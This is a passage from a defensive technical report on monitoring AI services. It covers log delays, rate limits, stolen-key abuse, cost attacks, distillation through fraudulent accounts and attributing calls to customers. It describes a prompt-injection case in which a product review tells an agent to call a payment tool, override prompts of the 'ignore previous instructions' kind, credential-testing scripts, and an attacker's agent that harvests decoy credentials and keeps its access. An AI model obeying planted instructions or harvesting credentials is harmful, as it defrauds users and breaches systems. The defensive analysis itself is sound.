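# Security operations for AI workloads: runtime monitoring, anomaly detection and automated changes to firewalls and rate limits

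## How the chain from log to blocked request works

Security operations means watching an organisation's computer systems for misuse and acting on it. It now covers AI workloads, which are running systems that serve a model's answers or let a model act, together with their keys, data and tools. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands in a loop until a task is finished. Customers' software usually reaches such a system through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another. The API identifies each customer by a key, a long secret string. Anyone who has the key can use the service on its owner's account. Providers count and bill this use in tokens, which are units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one.

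The examples from here on use an invented company that answers questions about documents for 5,000 customer accounts, each with one key. The company rents its model from a cloud provider, and a single cloud credential covers all its customers' traffic. Input and output tokens both cost $5 per million. A busy account sends at most 10 requests a minute of 1,500 tokens each, or 15,000 tokens, which cost 7.5 cents. Then someone steals one customer's key and sends 300 requests a minute of 8,000 tokens each. That is 2.4 million tokens a minute, which cost $12 a minute or $720 an hour, 160 times as much as the busiest legitimate account.

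### The path of one request

A request to this company first passes through a web application firewall (WAF), a filter in front of a web service that uses rules to allow, challenge or block each request. The rules can check the sender's network address, the headers (short labels sent with the request) and the body, which here holds the customer's text. Firewalls inspect only part of a long body. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, limits its firewall to the first 8 KB for some of its services. For others the default is 16 KB, which customers can raise to 64 KB. If the firewall allows the request, the uninspected part goes through too. Compression is another gap. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Azure Web Application Firewall on Azure Front Door*, compressed bodies reach that firewall still compressed.

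By default, the firewall inspects only the first 16 KB of a request. English text averages about four characters per token, so a normal 1,500-token request is about 6 KB and is inspected in full. An 8,000-token request from the stolen key is about 32 KB, so the firewall doesn't inspect the second half. AWS lets the company block all requests over the limit. That is reasonable for a login form, but here it would also block legitimate requests that contain long contracts.

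The request next reaches the API gateway, the entry point that checks keys, counts use, applies limits and passes requests on. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes the gateway's job as matching each request to its destination, applying policy and routing the request onward. The gateway is the first place where a request can be linked to an account. The firewall processes the key as an ordinary string in a header, but the gateway can look it up, find that it belongs to customer 3,112, and refuse it if the company has revoked it. The gateway can also enforce a rate limit, which caps requests or tokens per unit of time for one key, user, address or model. Without a limit, the gateway would let in requests made with the stolen key, because the key is valid.

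The application behind the gateway turns the customer's question into a prompt. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into eight stages. The user submits a prompt, the application collects the list of available tools, and it sends both to the model, which may draw on databases or stored memory. The model returns a plan, and the application runs the chosen tools, assembles a final prompt with the results, gets the final answer and delivers it. The middle stages can repeat many times. Only the application has access to the whole exchange, including documents and tool results that never passed through the firewall. It can refuse a single step, such as a payment, and let the rest continue.

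The cloud provider's hosted model, at the end of the path, receives a prompt and the company's one credential. The provider can refuse calls that break its content rules or exceed the company's quota, but it cannot tell customer 3,112 from the other 4,999 unless the company identifies the customer. If the provider suspends the credential, all 5,000 accounts lose service. A thief who steals that credential, rather than a customer's key, can call the model directly and bypass the firewall, the gateway and the application. The company would then find the theft only in the provider's logs or invoice.

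### From a log entry to a changed rule

Each of these systems logs what it handled and when, usually in its own format. A SIEM (security information and event management platform) gathers logs from many systems and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a baseline, a statistical description of normal use. For the invented company, a crude baseline would be "no account sends more than 10 requests a minute". SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software responds to alerts by following a playbook, a written sequence of steps that it can run with or without a person's approval.

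SIEM and SOAR are often sold together, but they carry different risks. A poor SIEM rule wastes an analyst's time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a poorly configured SOAR platform can misclassify regular user behaviour as an incident and isolate the user. It describes SOAR as usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

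Microsoft documents the full chain for Sentinel, its combined SIEM and SOAR service. An attacker sends a malicious request to a website, and the firewall logs it. Sentinel receives the log entry and stores it in searchable form. A detection rule finds the attack pattern and opens an incident for an analyst. The incident starts a playbook, which adds the attacker's address to a blocking rule in the firewall. The firewall then blocks later requests from that address. If the attacker moves to another address, the playbook adds that one too.

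The stolen key needs a different starting point, because its requests contain no attack pattern for the firewall to log. The evidence is in the gateway's log: one key, 300 requests, one minute. A rule that fires above 100 requests a minute from any key would catch it, and from there the loop runs as before. It takes time, though, and the thief goes on spending while it runs:

*total delay = log arrival + wait for the rule + playbook run + spread of the change*

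How quickly a log arrives depends on its source. AWS CloudTrail delivers logs of calls made with a cloud credential an average of about five minutes after the call, though AWS does not guarantee this time (*Working with CloudTrail log files*).

Logs also wait for the rule to run, because many SIEM rules are searches on a timer. Microsoft's *Create a scheduled analytics rule from scratch* gives five minutes as the shortest interval. A rule can miss logs that arrive late. In an example from Microsoft, a rule searches the last five minutes of events, and one event reaches the SIEM two minutes after it happened. The first run takes place before the event arrives, and by the second run the event is more than five minutes old, so it never triggers an alert. Sentinel therefore runs scheduled rules on a built-in five-minute delay to give late logs time to arrive. Microsoft also offers near-real-time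 rules, which run every minute on a two-minute delay and search events by arrival time.

Rules that combine several kinds of event can be much slower. According to Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, simple rules on its platform typically produce a detection less than five minutes after ingestion, while rules that correlate different events run every ten minutes or every hour, and even less often for very long time windows. In its worked example, one of two events arrives an hour late and misses the first run, so the detection comes about five hours after that event occurred. At $720 an hour, five hours of use of the stolen key would cost $3,600.

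Then the changed rule has to reach every server that enforces it, and large firewalls run at hundreds of sites. According to Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, a firewall change can take up to 20 minutes to spread across the service's global network. A second change submitted in that time waits in a queue, so the two together can take about 40 minutes. A playbook that adds addresses one by one as an attacker switches between them can run into this delay. AWS says changes to its own firewall take between a few seconds and several minutes to spread, and in that time an address can be blocked in one area and still allowed in another.

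The slowness is partly deliberate, because a fast channel to every server in the world would spread mistakes as quickly as blocks. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that Microsoft sends each customer's change to a few test sites first, then to widening groups of servers, with a health check at every stage. This used to take five to ten minutes. In October 2025 faulty configuration data got past the safeguards twice, and the second time it disrupted connections for every application on the platform. Microsoft then lengthened the process to about 45 minutes while it built further protections. The present 20 minutes is faster than that but still slower than before the failures.

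The table adds up the longest waits for the stolen key in three set-ups. It assumes that the gateway's log reaches the SIEM within a minute and that the playbook takes one minute. In the first column, the log travels during the rule's built-in delay, so its travel time adds nothing to the total.

| Longest wait, in minutes | Scheduled rule, slow spread | Near-real-time rule, slow spread | Near-real-time rule, fast spread |
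|---|---|---|---|
| Log arrival and built-in delay | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait for the next run | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Playbook run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of the change | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Cost at $12 a minute | $372 | $300 | $72 |

Paying for a faster rule saves the company $72 here. Making the change where it takes effect within a minute saves another $228, which is a good reason to consider refusing the key at the gateway before changing the firewall.

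Some firewalls can also count requests and throttle a sender without a SIEM. According to AWS's *Rate-based rule caveats*, such a rule usually lags by less than 30 seconds, but the lag can reach several minutes. Thirty seconds of requests on the stolen key cost $6. The longer loop through the SIEM is still useful because a firewall rule works only from the requests that reach the firewall. It cannot, for example, combine a burst of requests on one key with a password reset on the same account an hour earlier.

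### How AI traffic differs from web traffic

Web defences have mostly counted requests, because loading one page of an online shop costs the shop about as much as loading another. Model requests vary far more in cost. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users of a commercial model-serving platform and found inputs from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens. At the invented company's price, those inputs would cost from a twentieth of a cent to 50 cents each, but a request counter would count each as one request.

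The cost of whole sessions varies even more. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. The thief with the stolen key spends $178 in about 15 minutes, so a spending alarm set high enough not to go off for a $178 session would also miss those first 15 minutes. The sample is small and the developers used the agents for research, so the exact figures may not carry over to other customers.

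Harmful requests can also be perfectly well formed. A classic attack on a website's database puts stray quotation marks and database commands where a name should be, and a firewall can match that pattern. Zhang and colleagues argue that threats to language-model applications mostly lack such signatures and depend on context. One of their examples is a product review with a hidden sentence telling any agent that reads the page that the user has authorised a tip and that it should call the payment tool. The sentence is in ordinary English, in a document that the application fetched itself. The stolen key is a simpler example, since each request made with it could, on its own, have come from the customer.

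Agents make it hardest to tell an attack from normal use by request volume. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues gathered, one instruction from a person led to 8.8 model calls on average, and to more than 86 in 1% of cases. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of all repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one. They also saw many users of one model become active at the same moments. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that these were related accounts spreading their traffic to stay under the platform's limits.

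*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined two hours of traffic from May 2026 on two large clusters that serve a commercial coding agent. Software had triggered most of the requests, and a quarter of the sessions used more than 80% of the tokens. Each request resent the whole conversation so far but carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which requests belonged together. A security team has to do the same, in less time, to tell whether 300 requests are one long task or 300 separate ones.

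The requests are also long. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a median of 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens, with only 200 to 500 output tokens, across about 2.2 million requests over four days. Suppose a customer of the invented company connects such an agent to its key, and the agent makes 10 calls a minute with 50,000 tokens each. The request count stays within the normal ceiling, but the key now uses 500,000 tokens a minute, at a cost of $2.50 a minute, which is about 33 times the busiest account until then. A rule that counts requests would not fire, but one that fires at twenty times normal token use would flag both this customer and the thief, and the playbook would block them both.

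## The misuse that shows up as abnormal access

Token volume alone cannot distinguish the customer's agent from the thief, and some kinds of misuse barely raise it. Other traces can distinguish the two, and some appear before the expensive requests begin.

### Stolen keys and cloud credentials

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run language models at the owner's expense. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several such thefts in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group produced with Mandiant, reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some companies before anyone revoked the access.

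The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One group ran a fake sign-up page for a community of AI model users and persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active session token, which proves to a service that someone has already logged in. With that token, the group needed no password or second login factor, so the victim may not see any failed logins.

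Some thieves supply resellers, which pool stolen access and sell it by subscription. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes one called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. In round figures:

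*loss per minute = $1,000,000 ÷ 480 minutes ≈ $2,083*

A ten-minute delay in cutting off that supplier would cost about $20,800. The calls came at more than 1,000 a minute, about 3.5 times the invented thief's 300, and each cost about $2, 50 times the thief's 4 cents. Most of the difference in the bill therefore comes from the price of each call, which suggests very long prompts, expensive models or both.

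The calculation assumes that the calls and the bill belong to the same incident, as Markovic reports. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) covers the same study but gives the two figures separately. If they come from different incidents, the safer figure is $100,000 in a day, or about $69 a minute. The table applies each rate to a ten-minute delay and to the fastest and slowest loops calculated for the invented company (6 and 31 minutes).

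| Loss rate | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 31 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented thief, $12 a minute | $72 | $120 | $372 |
| $100,000 in a day, about $69 a minute | $420 | $690 | $2,150 |
| $1 million in eight hours, about $2,083 a minute | $12,500 | $20,800 | $64,600 |

At the highest rate the faster loop saves about $52,000 per theft, which would pay for a good deal of engineering.

Two years earlier the traffic was much slower. The security company Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking, recorded just over 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, on 11 July 2024. That averaged only 59 requests a minute, although CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* presents the day as a spike.

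A theft in progress can also leave traces other than volume. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never switched on the model services that the thief used, so their activation was evidence. Sugue reports that the study advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. One attacker created service accounts, which are logins meant for software, and soon deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. A new account has no history to compare its use with, so the fact that accounts are being created and deleted is a better clue than the traffic on any one of them.

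Resale of a key should also be visible in the prompts. Normal customers of the invented company ask about their own contracts, while the many strangers using a resold key would ask about unrelated subjects, probably in several languages.

### Test calls and scans before the theft

Thieves usually check that a credential works before they use or sell it. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026), written for the monitoring company Datadog, examines two scripts that test lists of AWS credentials for access to Bedrock. The script it describes in detail first queries AWS to identify the credential's owner. The script then lists the available models in each region and sends one of them the word "ping", with the reply capped at four tokens. If it gets any successful reply, it marks the credential as usable. One of the scripts also checks the account for promotional credits, which make the credential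 more valuable.

At the invented company's price, a test of about ten tokens would cost 0.005 cents, far too little to trigger a spending alarm. The sequence of calls is easier to spot. The company's software sends prompts to one model in one region all day, and it has no reason to look up whose credential it is using or to list models in other regions. A developer setting up a new feature might do both. The lookup, the listing and the test are therefore strong evidence of misuse on the credential that serves customers, but not on a developer's own.

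Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports much the same sequence after researchers deliberately leaked working AWS keys in an experiment. AWS describes a wider range of signs in a worked scenario on its security blog, where the security team receives alerts about failed permission changes in one region, sign-ins without a second login factor, and unusual Bedrock calls from another region.

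Attackers can test stolen credentials almost immediately. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) planted decoy AWS credentials on a group of fake machines. Over six days, someone using rented Google Cloud machines stole 53 of the credentials and tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest text model within ten seconds of stealing it. The scanning software also used dozens or hundreds of false names in each run, including those of well-known AI crawlers, so a rule that counted requests per name would have found little.

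Ten seconds is much shorter than even the six-minute loop, so a response triggered by a log entry cannot prevent the test. It may still stop the heavy use, especially if the thief has to find a buyer first.

Some model servers don't require a key. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a study for the company Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract attackers, to imitate exposed AI servers. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Those figures imply 36 days of recording, but a longer account by Cohen and Fogel gives 40 days, which would make the average 875.

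The operation Cohen and Fogel named worked in stages. Bots scanned the internet for open servers, test calls followed two to eight hours later on average, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access at 40–60% below the normal price. The test calls used placeholder keys such as "sk-test", which no real customer would have. Cohen and Fogel also advise watching for a single address that tries several kinds of model server in turn.

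The 35,000 sessions were attempted attacks on decoys, and only some belonged to this operation. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give models a standard way to connect to files, databases and other tools. A company whose servers all require keys would see similar attempts in its logs but should lose little to them.

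Such attempts begin soon after a server goes online. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that attacks aimed at weaknesses in AI software took a median of 19.5 hours to reach a new decoy in MadPot, AWS's honeypot network, in 2024, and 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest arrived in 87 seconds. A developer who opens a test server to the internet for an afternoon should therefore expect attack attempts.

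### Heavy use meant to run up the bill

A cost attack, also called denial of wallet, is deliberate heavy use meant to run up the victim's bill. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key if the service has a free tier, a flat monthly price or a public chatbot. There is much less evidence of such attacks than of theft, because the thieves in the Google and Pillar cases mostly wanted to use the models or sell access to them. Theft and cost attacks can look alike in a usage log, and Cohen and Fogel list the stolen computing in the campaign they describe under "Cost Harvesting", an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

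The content of the requests is more likely to differ. Someone who stole or bought access wants useful answers, while an attacker trying to run up costs only needs expensive ones and can fill every request with as much text as the service accepts. Suppose the invented company charges a flat monthly fee and an attacker opens 100 accounts. Each account sends 10 requests a minute, the normal ceiling, but each request contains 100,000 tokens. One account then costs the company $5 a minute, and all 100 cost $500 a minute, or $30,000 an hour.

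A customer working through long contracts also sends long requests, but the documents differ and the customer asks follow-up questions about them. The attacker's text is more likely to be repetitive or meaningless, with no follow-up questions, and the attacker's accounts are likely to be new.

A patient attacker is harder to find. If the same 100 accounts each used only 50 cents' worth of tokens an hour, each would cost about a ninth as much as the busiest legitimate account, but together they would still cost $36,000 in a month. The company could detect the attack only by comparing accounts with one another, for instance by their opening dates, payment methods and requests.

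Public chatbots have no customer accounts to compare. Cohen and Fogel found attackers targeting customer-support and sales bots that had no login or rate limit. The Hacker News also mentions people who manipulate support chatbots into writing program code for them. This theft is small, and easy to recognise when a shop's chatbot starts returning pages of code. The shop has no key to revoke, so it can act only on the visitor's address or session.

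### Copying a model through many accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies distilled Anthropic's model Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

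That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The invented company's busiest legitimate account could send as many requests in 67 minutes. The number per account varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. Even so, an account that spread 3,400 requests over a month would send fewer than five an hour.

The evidence is in the similarities between accounts. Anthropic found that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek had synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. This is harmless on its own, but Anthropic describes variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model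 during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Each clue also has innocent explanations. Ordinary customers try new models too, and scheduled jobs that start on the hour make unrelated accounts busy at the same time. The case is stronger when the same group of accounts shares a payment method, a timetable and a set of prompts. Anthropic also based its attribution on request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check that attribution from the published account. Anthropic also has an interest in it, as a competitor and as a supporter of the export controls it says the findings justify.

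The copying companies bought access from resellers, as Jet Night's customers do. These resellers spread one customer's work over thousands of accounts, whereas a reseller of stolen keys puts many strangers behind one account. One reseller used by the copying companies managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

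Speed matters much less here than in a key theft. Anthropic gives no dates for the campaigns, but if MiniMax's 13 million exchanges took 30 days, they averaged about 300 a minute. A ten-minute delay would then let through roughly 3,000 exchanges, or 0.02% of the total. The defender can spend hours or days linking the accounts before acting, and has good reason to, because banning them one at a time mostly prompts the reseller to open others.

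### Repeated hostile prompts

Some attackers try to get a model to break its rules. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model should refuse to give. Prompt injection puts instructions into text the model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded file. Attackers also try to extract the system prompt, the instructions the application gives the model before the user's question. Cohen and Fogel saw all three kinds of attempt at their honeypots, including prompts that told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but they don't give the number in their summary.

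Attackers repeat such prompts because a low success rate per attempt is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the odds, but a model that refuses one version of a prompt will often refuse similar ones, which lowers them.

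At the invented company, 300 attempts at 10 a minute would take half an hour without exceeding the normal ceiling. At 200 tokens each, they would cost 30 cents in total. The trace is therefore in the prompts and replies, as a run of near-identical prompts that mostly end in a refusal or an error from the provider's content filter. An attacker who has succeeded has no reason to continue, so a sudden stop can be the most important part of the trace, and an analyst should read the last answer first.

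The sender may also be innocent. A customer's own security team might be testing the service, or a law firm might upload a case file that quotes a jailbreak. With prompt injection, the account holder can be the victim, as in Zhang and colleagues' product review example, where blocking the account would punish the person the attacker tried to rob.

### Agents that make unusual tool calls

An agent can do damage with very few requests. In the product-review example, the hijacked agent has permission to use the payment tool and needs to call it only once, and the money could be gone within seconds. The call is suspicious because the user had asked for something else, which no one can notice unless the log records both the task and the tool call.

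In a longer example, AWS watched an attacker's agent in MadPot. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes a decoy MCP server that offered fake tools, including one that appeared to return cloud credentials. The agent requested the list of tools and chose the credentials tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the decoy credentials and opened a second connection. It then set up scheduled jobs to keep its access and listed storage areas and user accounts. 林 adds that the agent tried five ways of moving test data out, switching whenever one failed.

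The agent took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about 7.4 a minute. That is below the hypothetical company's normal ceiling of 10 requests, so a rule based on volume would have missed it. The order of the actions was far more unusual than their number, since an agent that answers questions about documents has no reason to collect credentials and then list user accounts. The agent was the attacker's own, but a company's agent that followed hostile instructions could leave a similar sequence in the logs if it had similar tools.

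Automated intrusions can also be far faster. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* examines the AWS logs of an intrusion involving CyberStrikeAI, an AI hacking tool. The burst in the title averages one call every 2.5 milliseconds. CloudTrail takes about five minutes to deliver a log entry, so no response triggered by those logs could have stopped the burst.

The whole intrusion lasted 16 days, however, and involved eight identities in four AWS accounts, so a response within minutes could still have prevented most of it. The speed of the calls shows only that software made them. Ordinary programs that set up cloud servers also send calls in bursts, so an analyst has to check which calls were made and whether that identity had made them before.

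A faulty agent can produce abnormal traffic without any attacker. Suppose a customer's agent gets stuck repeating a failing tool call, making 10 requests a minute. Each request resends the conversation, which starts at 50,000 tokens and grows by 500 with every attempt. Before any discount for repeated text, the cost rises from about $2.60 in the first minute to nearly $10 in the thirtieth, and the half hour costs $187. The hypothetical thief spends close to that in 16 minutes, but the faulty agent's log differs because the key, address and task stay the same, and the same tool call returns the same error 300 times.

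## Collecting the logs and tying them to an identity

To tell that faulty agent from a thief, an analyst needs the key, the address, the task and the repeated error. These are usually in different logs, several of which are off by default.

### What each log contains

An entry in AWS's firewall log contains the time, the sender's address, the headers, the rules that the request matched and the outcome. AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic* lists the possible outcomes as allow, block and two kinds of challenge. The entry leaves out the body, so it doesn't include the prompt. If a rule matches text in the body, AWS leaves the name of the matching field blank. Customers have to enable the log. Entries can arrive after a brief delay, and AWS warns that on rare occasions some never arrive, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that nobody sent the request.

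The headers include the customer's key in full unless the company redacts that field. The firewall also keeps samples of requests outside the log, and AWS says the log's redaction setting has no effect on those samples.

The gateway's log can record the customer, the address and the response code as soon as each request finishes, so it is the most useful log for the stolen key. It doesn't record what the application does next, and what it includes by default depends on the product. For example, AWS's gateway for agent tools removes the contents of requests and responses from its audit events but keeps the claims in the caller's login token, which identify the caller (AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*).

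A cloud audit log records which identity called which cloud operation, and from what IP address. AWS turns on a basic version for every account, with 90 days of history. It includes model calls made through bedrock-runtime, one of Bedrock's two endpoints, at no extra charge. The other endpoint, bedrock-mantle, accepts software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's APIs. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, customers must turn on logging of model calls there and pay for it. By default, the log includes only requests for the list of models on that endpoint, so it would show a thief checking which models are available but not the heavy use that followed.

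Searches can also miss calls that CloudTrail did record. Model calls change nothing in the account, so CloudTrail marks them as read-only, and AWS's *Resource Hijacking* warns that an analyst who filters for changes won't see them, even when a thief is making them. The same page says some thieves ask AWS to raise the account's quota for model requests, and the filter should still show those quota increase requests.

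CloudTrail is often faster than the five-minute average that AWS gives. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today*, measured a week of events in the accounts of the security company Tracebit. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with little activity, nearly every event took five minutes. Cox infers that the first event starts a five-minute timer and that CloudTrail sends everything it has gathered when the timer ends. A thief who tests a credential in a region the company never uses would therefore have close to five minutes before the event reached the logs. These figures come from one company and may differ at others.

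Model invocation logging is the Bedrock log that contains the full prompts and replies, along with token counts and the caller's cloud identity. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says it is off by default. A customer has to enable it separately in each account and region, and it doesn't cover bedrock-mantle. AWS has partly filled that gap with usage metrics, announced in *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026), which can show a surge in usage but not the content of the prompts.

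The invocation log has no field for the caller's network address. It also stores any prompt over 100 KB in a separate file. At four characters per token, 100 KB is about 25,000 tokens, so a search of the main log would find none of the prompt text from an agent that sends 50,000 tokens per request. AWS describes cost estimates made from this log as near real-time, which is too vague for planning a response, so the company should measure how long a few test calls take to appear in the log.

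An agent trace is a linked record of every step in one task, including the tools called, their arguments and their results. The application's developers usually have to add tracing themselves. CloudTrail can log each call to an agent hosted on Bedrock, but this logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. An application that sends each step as it finishes can give a warning within seconds, while a trace sent only at the end of the task can only help explain what went wrong.

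Billing data needs no setup, but it is the slowest source. AWS refreshes it at least once a day, according to *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*. In 24 hours, the hypothetical thief would spend $17,280. The supplier to the reseller Jet Night needed less than eight hours, so they could have started and finished between two refreshes. Customers can opt in to hourly figures, but AWS may take up to 48 hours to provide the first ones. Multiplying logged token counts by the list price gives a much faster estimate. It ignores discounts, but a 20% error hardly matters when spending on a key is 160 times the normal maximum.

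### A minimum record for one model call

The company can avoid much of this searching by writing its own record of each model call. The gateway supplies the key's identifier and the sender's address, and the application adds the rest. The table shows such a record for one of the thief's requests, compared with Bedrock's invocation log and the 2025 versions of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for describing what software does.

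| Field | Example | Bedrock invocation log | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:11 UTC | Yes | Yes |
| Key identifier | key-3112-a | No, only the company's cloud identity | No standard field |
| End user | Customer 3,112, user 17 | Only if the caller adds it | General field for a user |
| Address | 203.0.113.9 | No | General field for a client |
| Model and version | Version that replied | Model or profile requested | Separate fields for model requested and model that replied |
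| Input and output tokens | 7,600 and 400 | Yes | Yes |
| Tool called | Document search | Only within the prompt or reply | Yes |
| Policy decision | Allowed | No separate field | No standard field |
| Trace number | 4bf92f | Only if the caller adds it | Yes |

The key identifier should be a label the company assigns, because logging the key itself would turn the log into a list of working keys. The policy decision records whether a filter or limit allowed the call. The company should log refused calls too, because a run of refusals may be the only trace of someone testing keys or trying jailbreaks. Using OpenTelemetry field names where they exist makes it easier to combine records from different products, but the company would have to define its own fields for the key identifier and the policy decision.

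The trace number links all the calls that belong to one task. Without it, the company would have to work out which calls belong together, as the researchers had to when grouping a coding agent's requests into sessions.

### How the customer's identity gets lost

Suppose the company's customers send a million requests a day, or about 694 a minute, and each request uses 1,500 tokens and one model call. The application calls Bedrock with the company's one credential and doesn't pass on the customer's key or address, so Bedrock logs every call under one identity. When the thief adds 300 calls a minute, that identity's token use more than triples. The provider's log then shows that something is wrong, but not which of the 5,000 customers is involved.

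The gateway can pass the customer's number to the application, which can pass it on to Bedrock in two ways, both described in AWS's *Frequently asked questions* on Bedrock costs. In the first, the application starts a separate cloud session for each customer and names the session after that customer. Bedrock automatically logs the name with every call. The application can reuse a session until it expires. A tag on the session can also add the customer's identity to the billing totals.

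The second way is to attach the number to each call as metadata. This avoids managing thousands of sessions, and the metadata can also include the trace number. But the metadata appears only in the invocation log, so it is lost if that log is off. Because Bedrock also accepts calls without the metadata, AWS recommends adding it in one shared layer and blocking any calls to Bedrock that bypass that layer. agentgateway, a gateway for AI traffic, can serve as this layer and add the metadata as its last change to each request.

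The company has to get the customer number by looking up the key itself. If the gateway accepted a number from the incoming request, the thief could enter someone else's, and an automated block would hit the wrong account. AWS's examples use an email address as the label, but a number is safer because everyone who can read the logs can read the label.

A customer account may also cover many people. If a law firm with 200 lawyers uses one key, the gateway can identify only the firm. The firm could attach a number for each lawyer to its requests, which might let the company stop one person's session without cutting off the other 199. Microsoft's security alerts for AI services have optional fields for this, including the end user's ID, address and application name. Swift (2025) notes in *Defender for AI services* that missing context slows investigations. But the company can't verify the lawyers'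 numbers, so someone who stole the firm's key could invent a new one for every request.

### The case for logging every stage

Zhang and colleagues want applications to record far more than this minimum. They assume that every large software system has defects, and add that because a language model's output varies, engineers can't give the formal guarantees that are sometimes possible for ordinary code. Operators should therefore expect failures and attacks as a normal part of operation. Conventional security teams already monitor laptops and servers on this assumption, and Zhang and colleagues propose the equivalent for applications built on language models.

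For each of 14 kinds of threat, the paper identifies the stages where an attack can enter and the evidence to log there. To trace instructions hidden in web pages, the application would log an identifier and a fingerprint of each document it retrieves. A page that repeatedly appears before rule violations is the likely source. To detect cost attacks, the application would log how often it reuses a stored answer. An attacker who adds random characters to a repeated question forces the system to compute the answer each time, and in the paper's example this reduces the share of reused answers from 40% to 2%.

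Zhang and colleagues consider three alternatives to monitoring. Red teaming happens only occasionally and covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Filters check single inputs, outputs or actions and can miss an attack spread over several stages. Training a model to behave safely helps, but no model is perfect. They consider all three useful but argue that none shows what happened across the whole application after release.

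This is a good argument for having monitoring as well. Zhang and colleagues go further and call the lack of monitoring the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment. That claim would need evidence about how many real failures monitoring would have caught, and the paper reports no test of this. Its premise also applies to monitoring, which will have defects of its own. The invented company also couldn't collect all the proposed signals, because some come from inside the model, which the company only rents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask cloud providers to give customers more access.

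### Whether to store full prompts

The strongest reason to keep prompts is that the signs of a resold key or a successful jailbreak may appear nowhere else.

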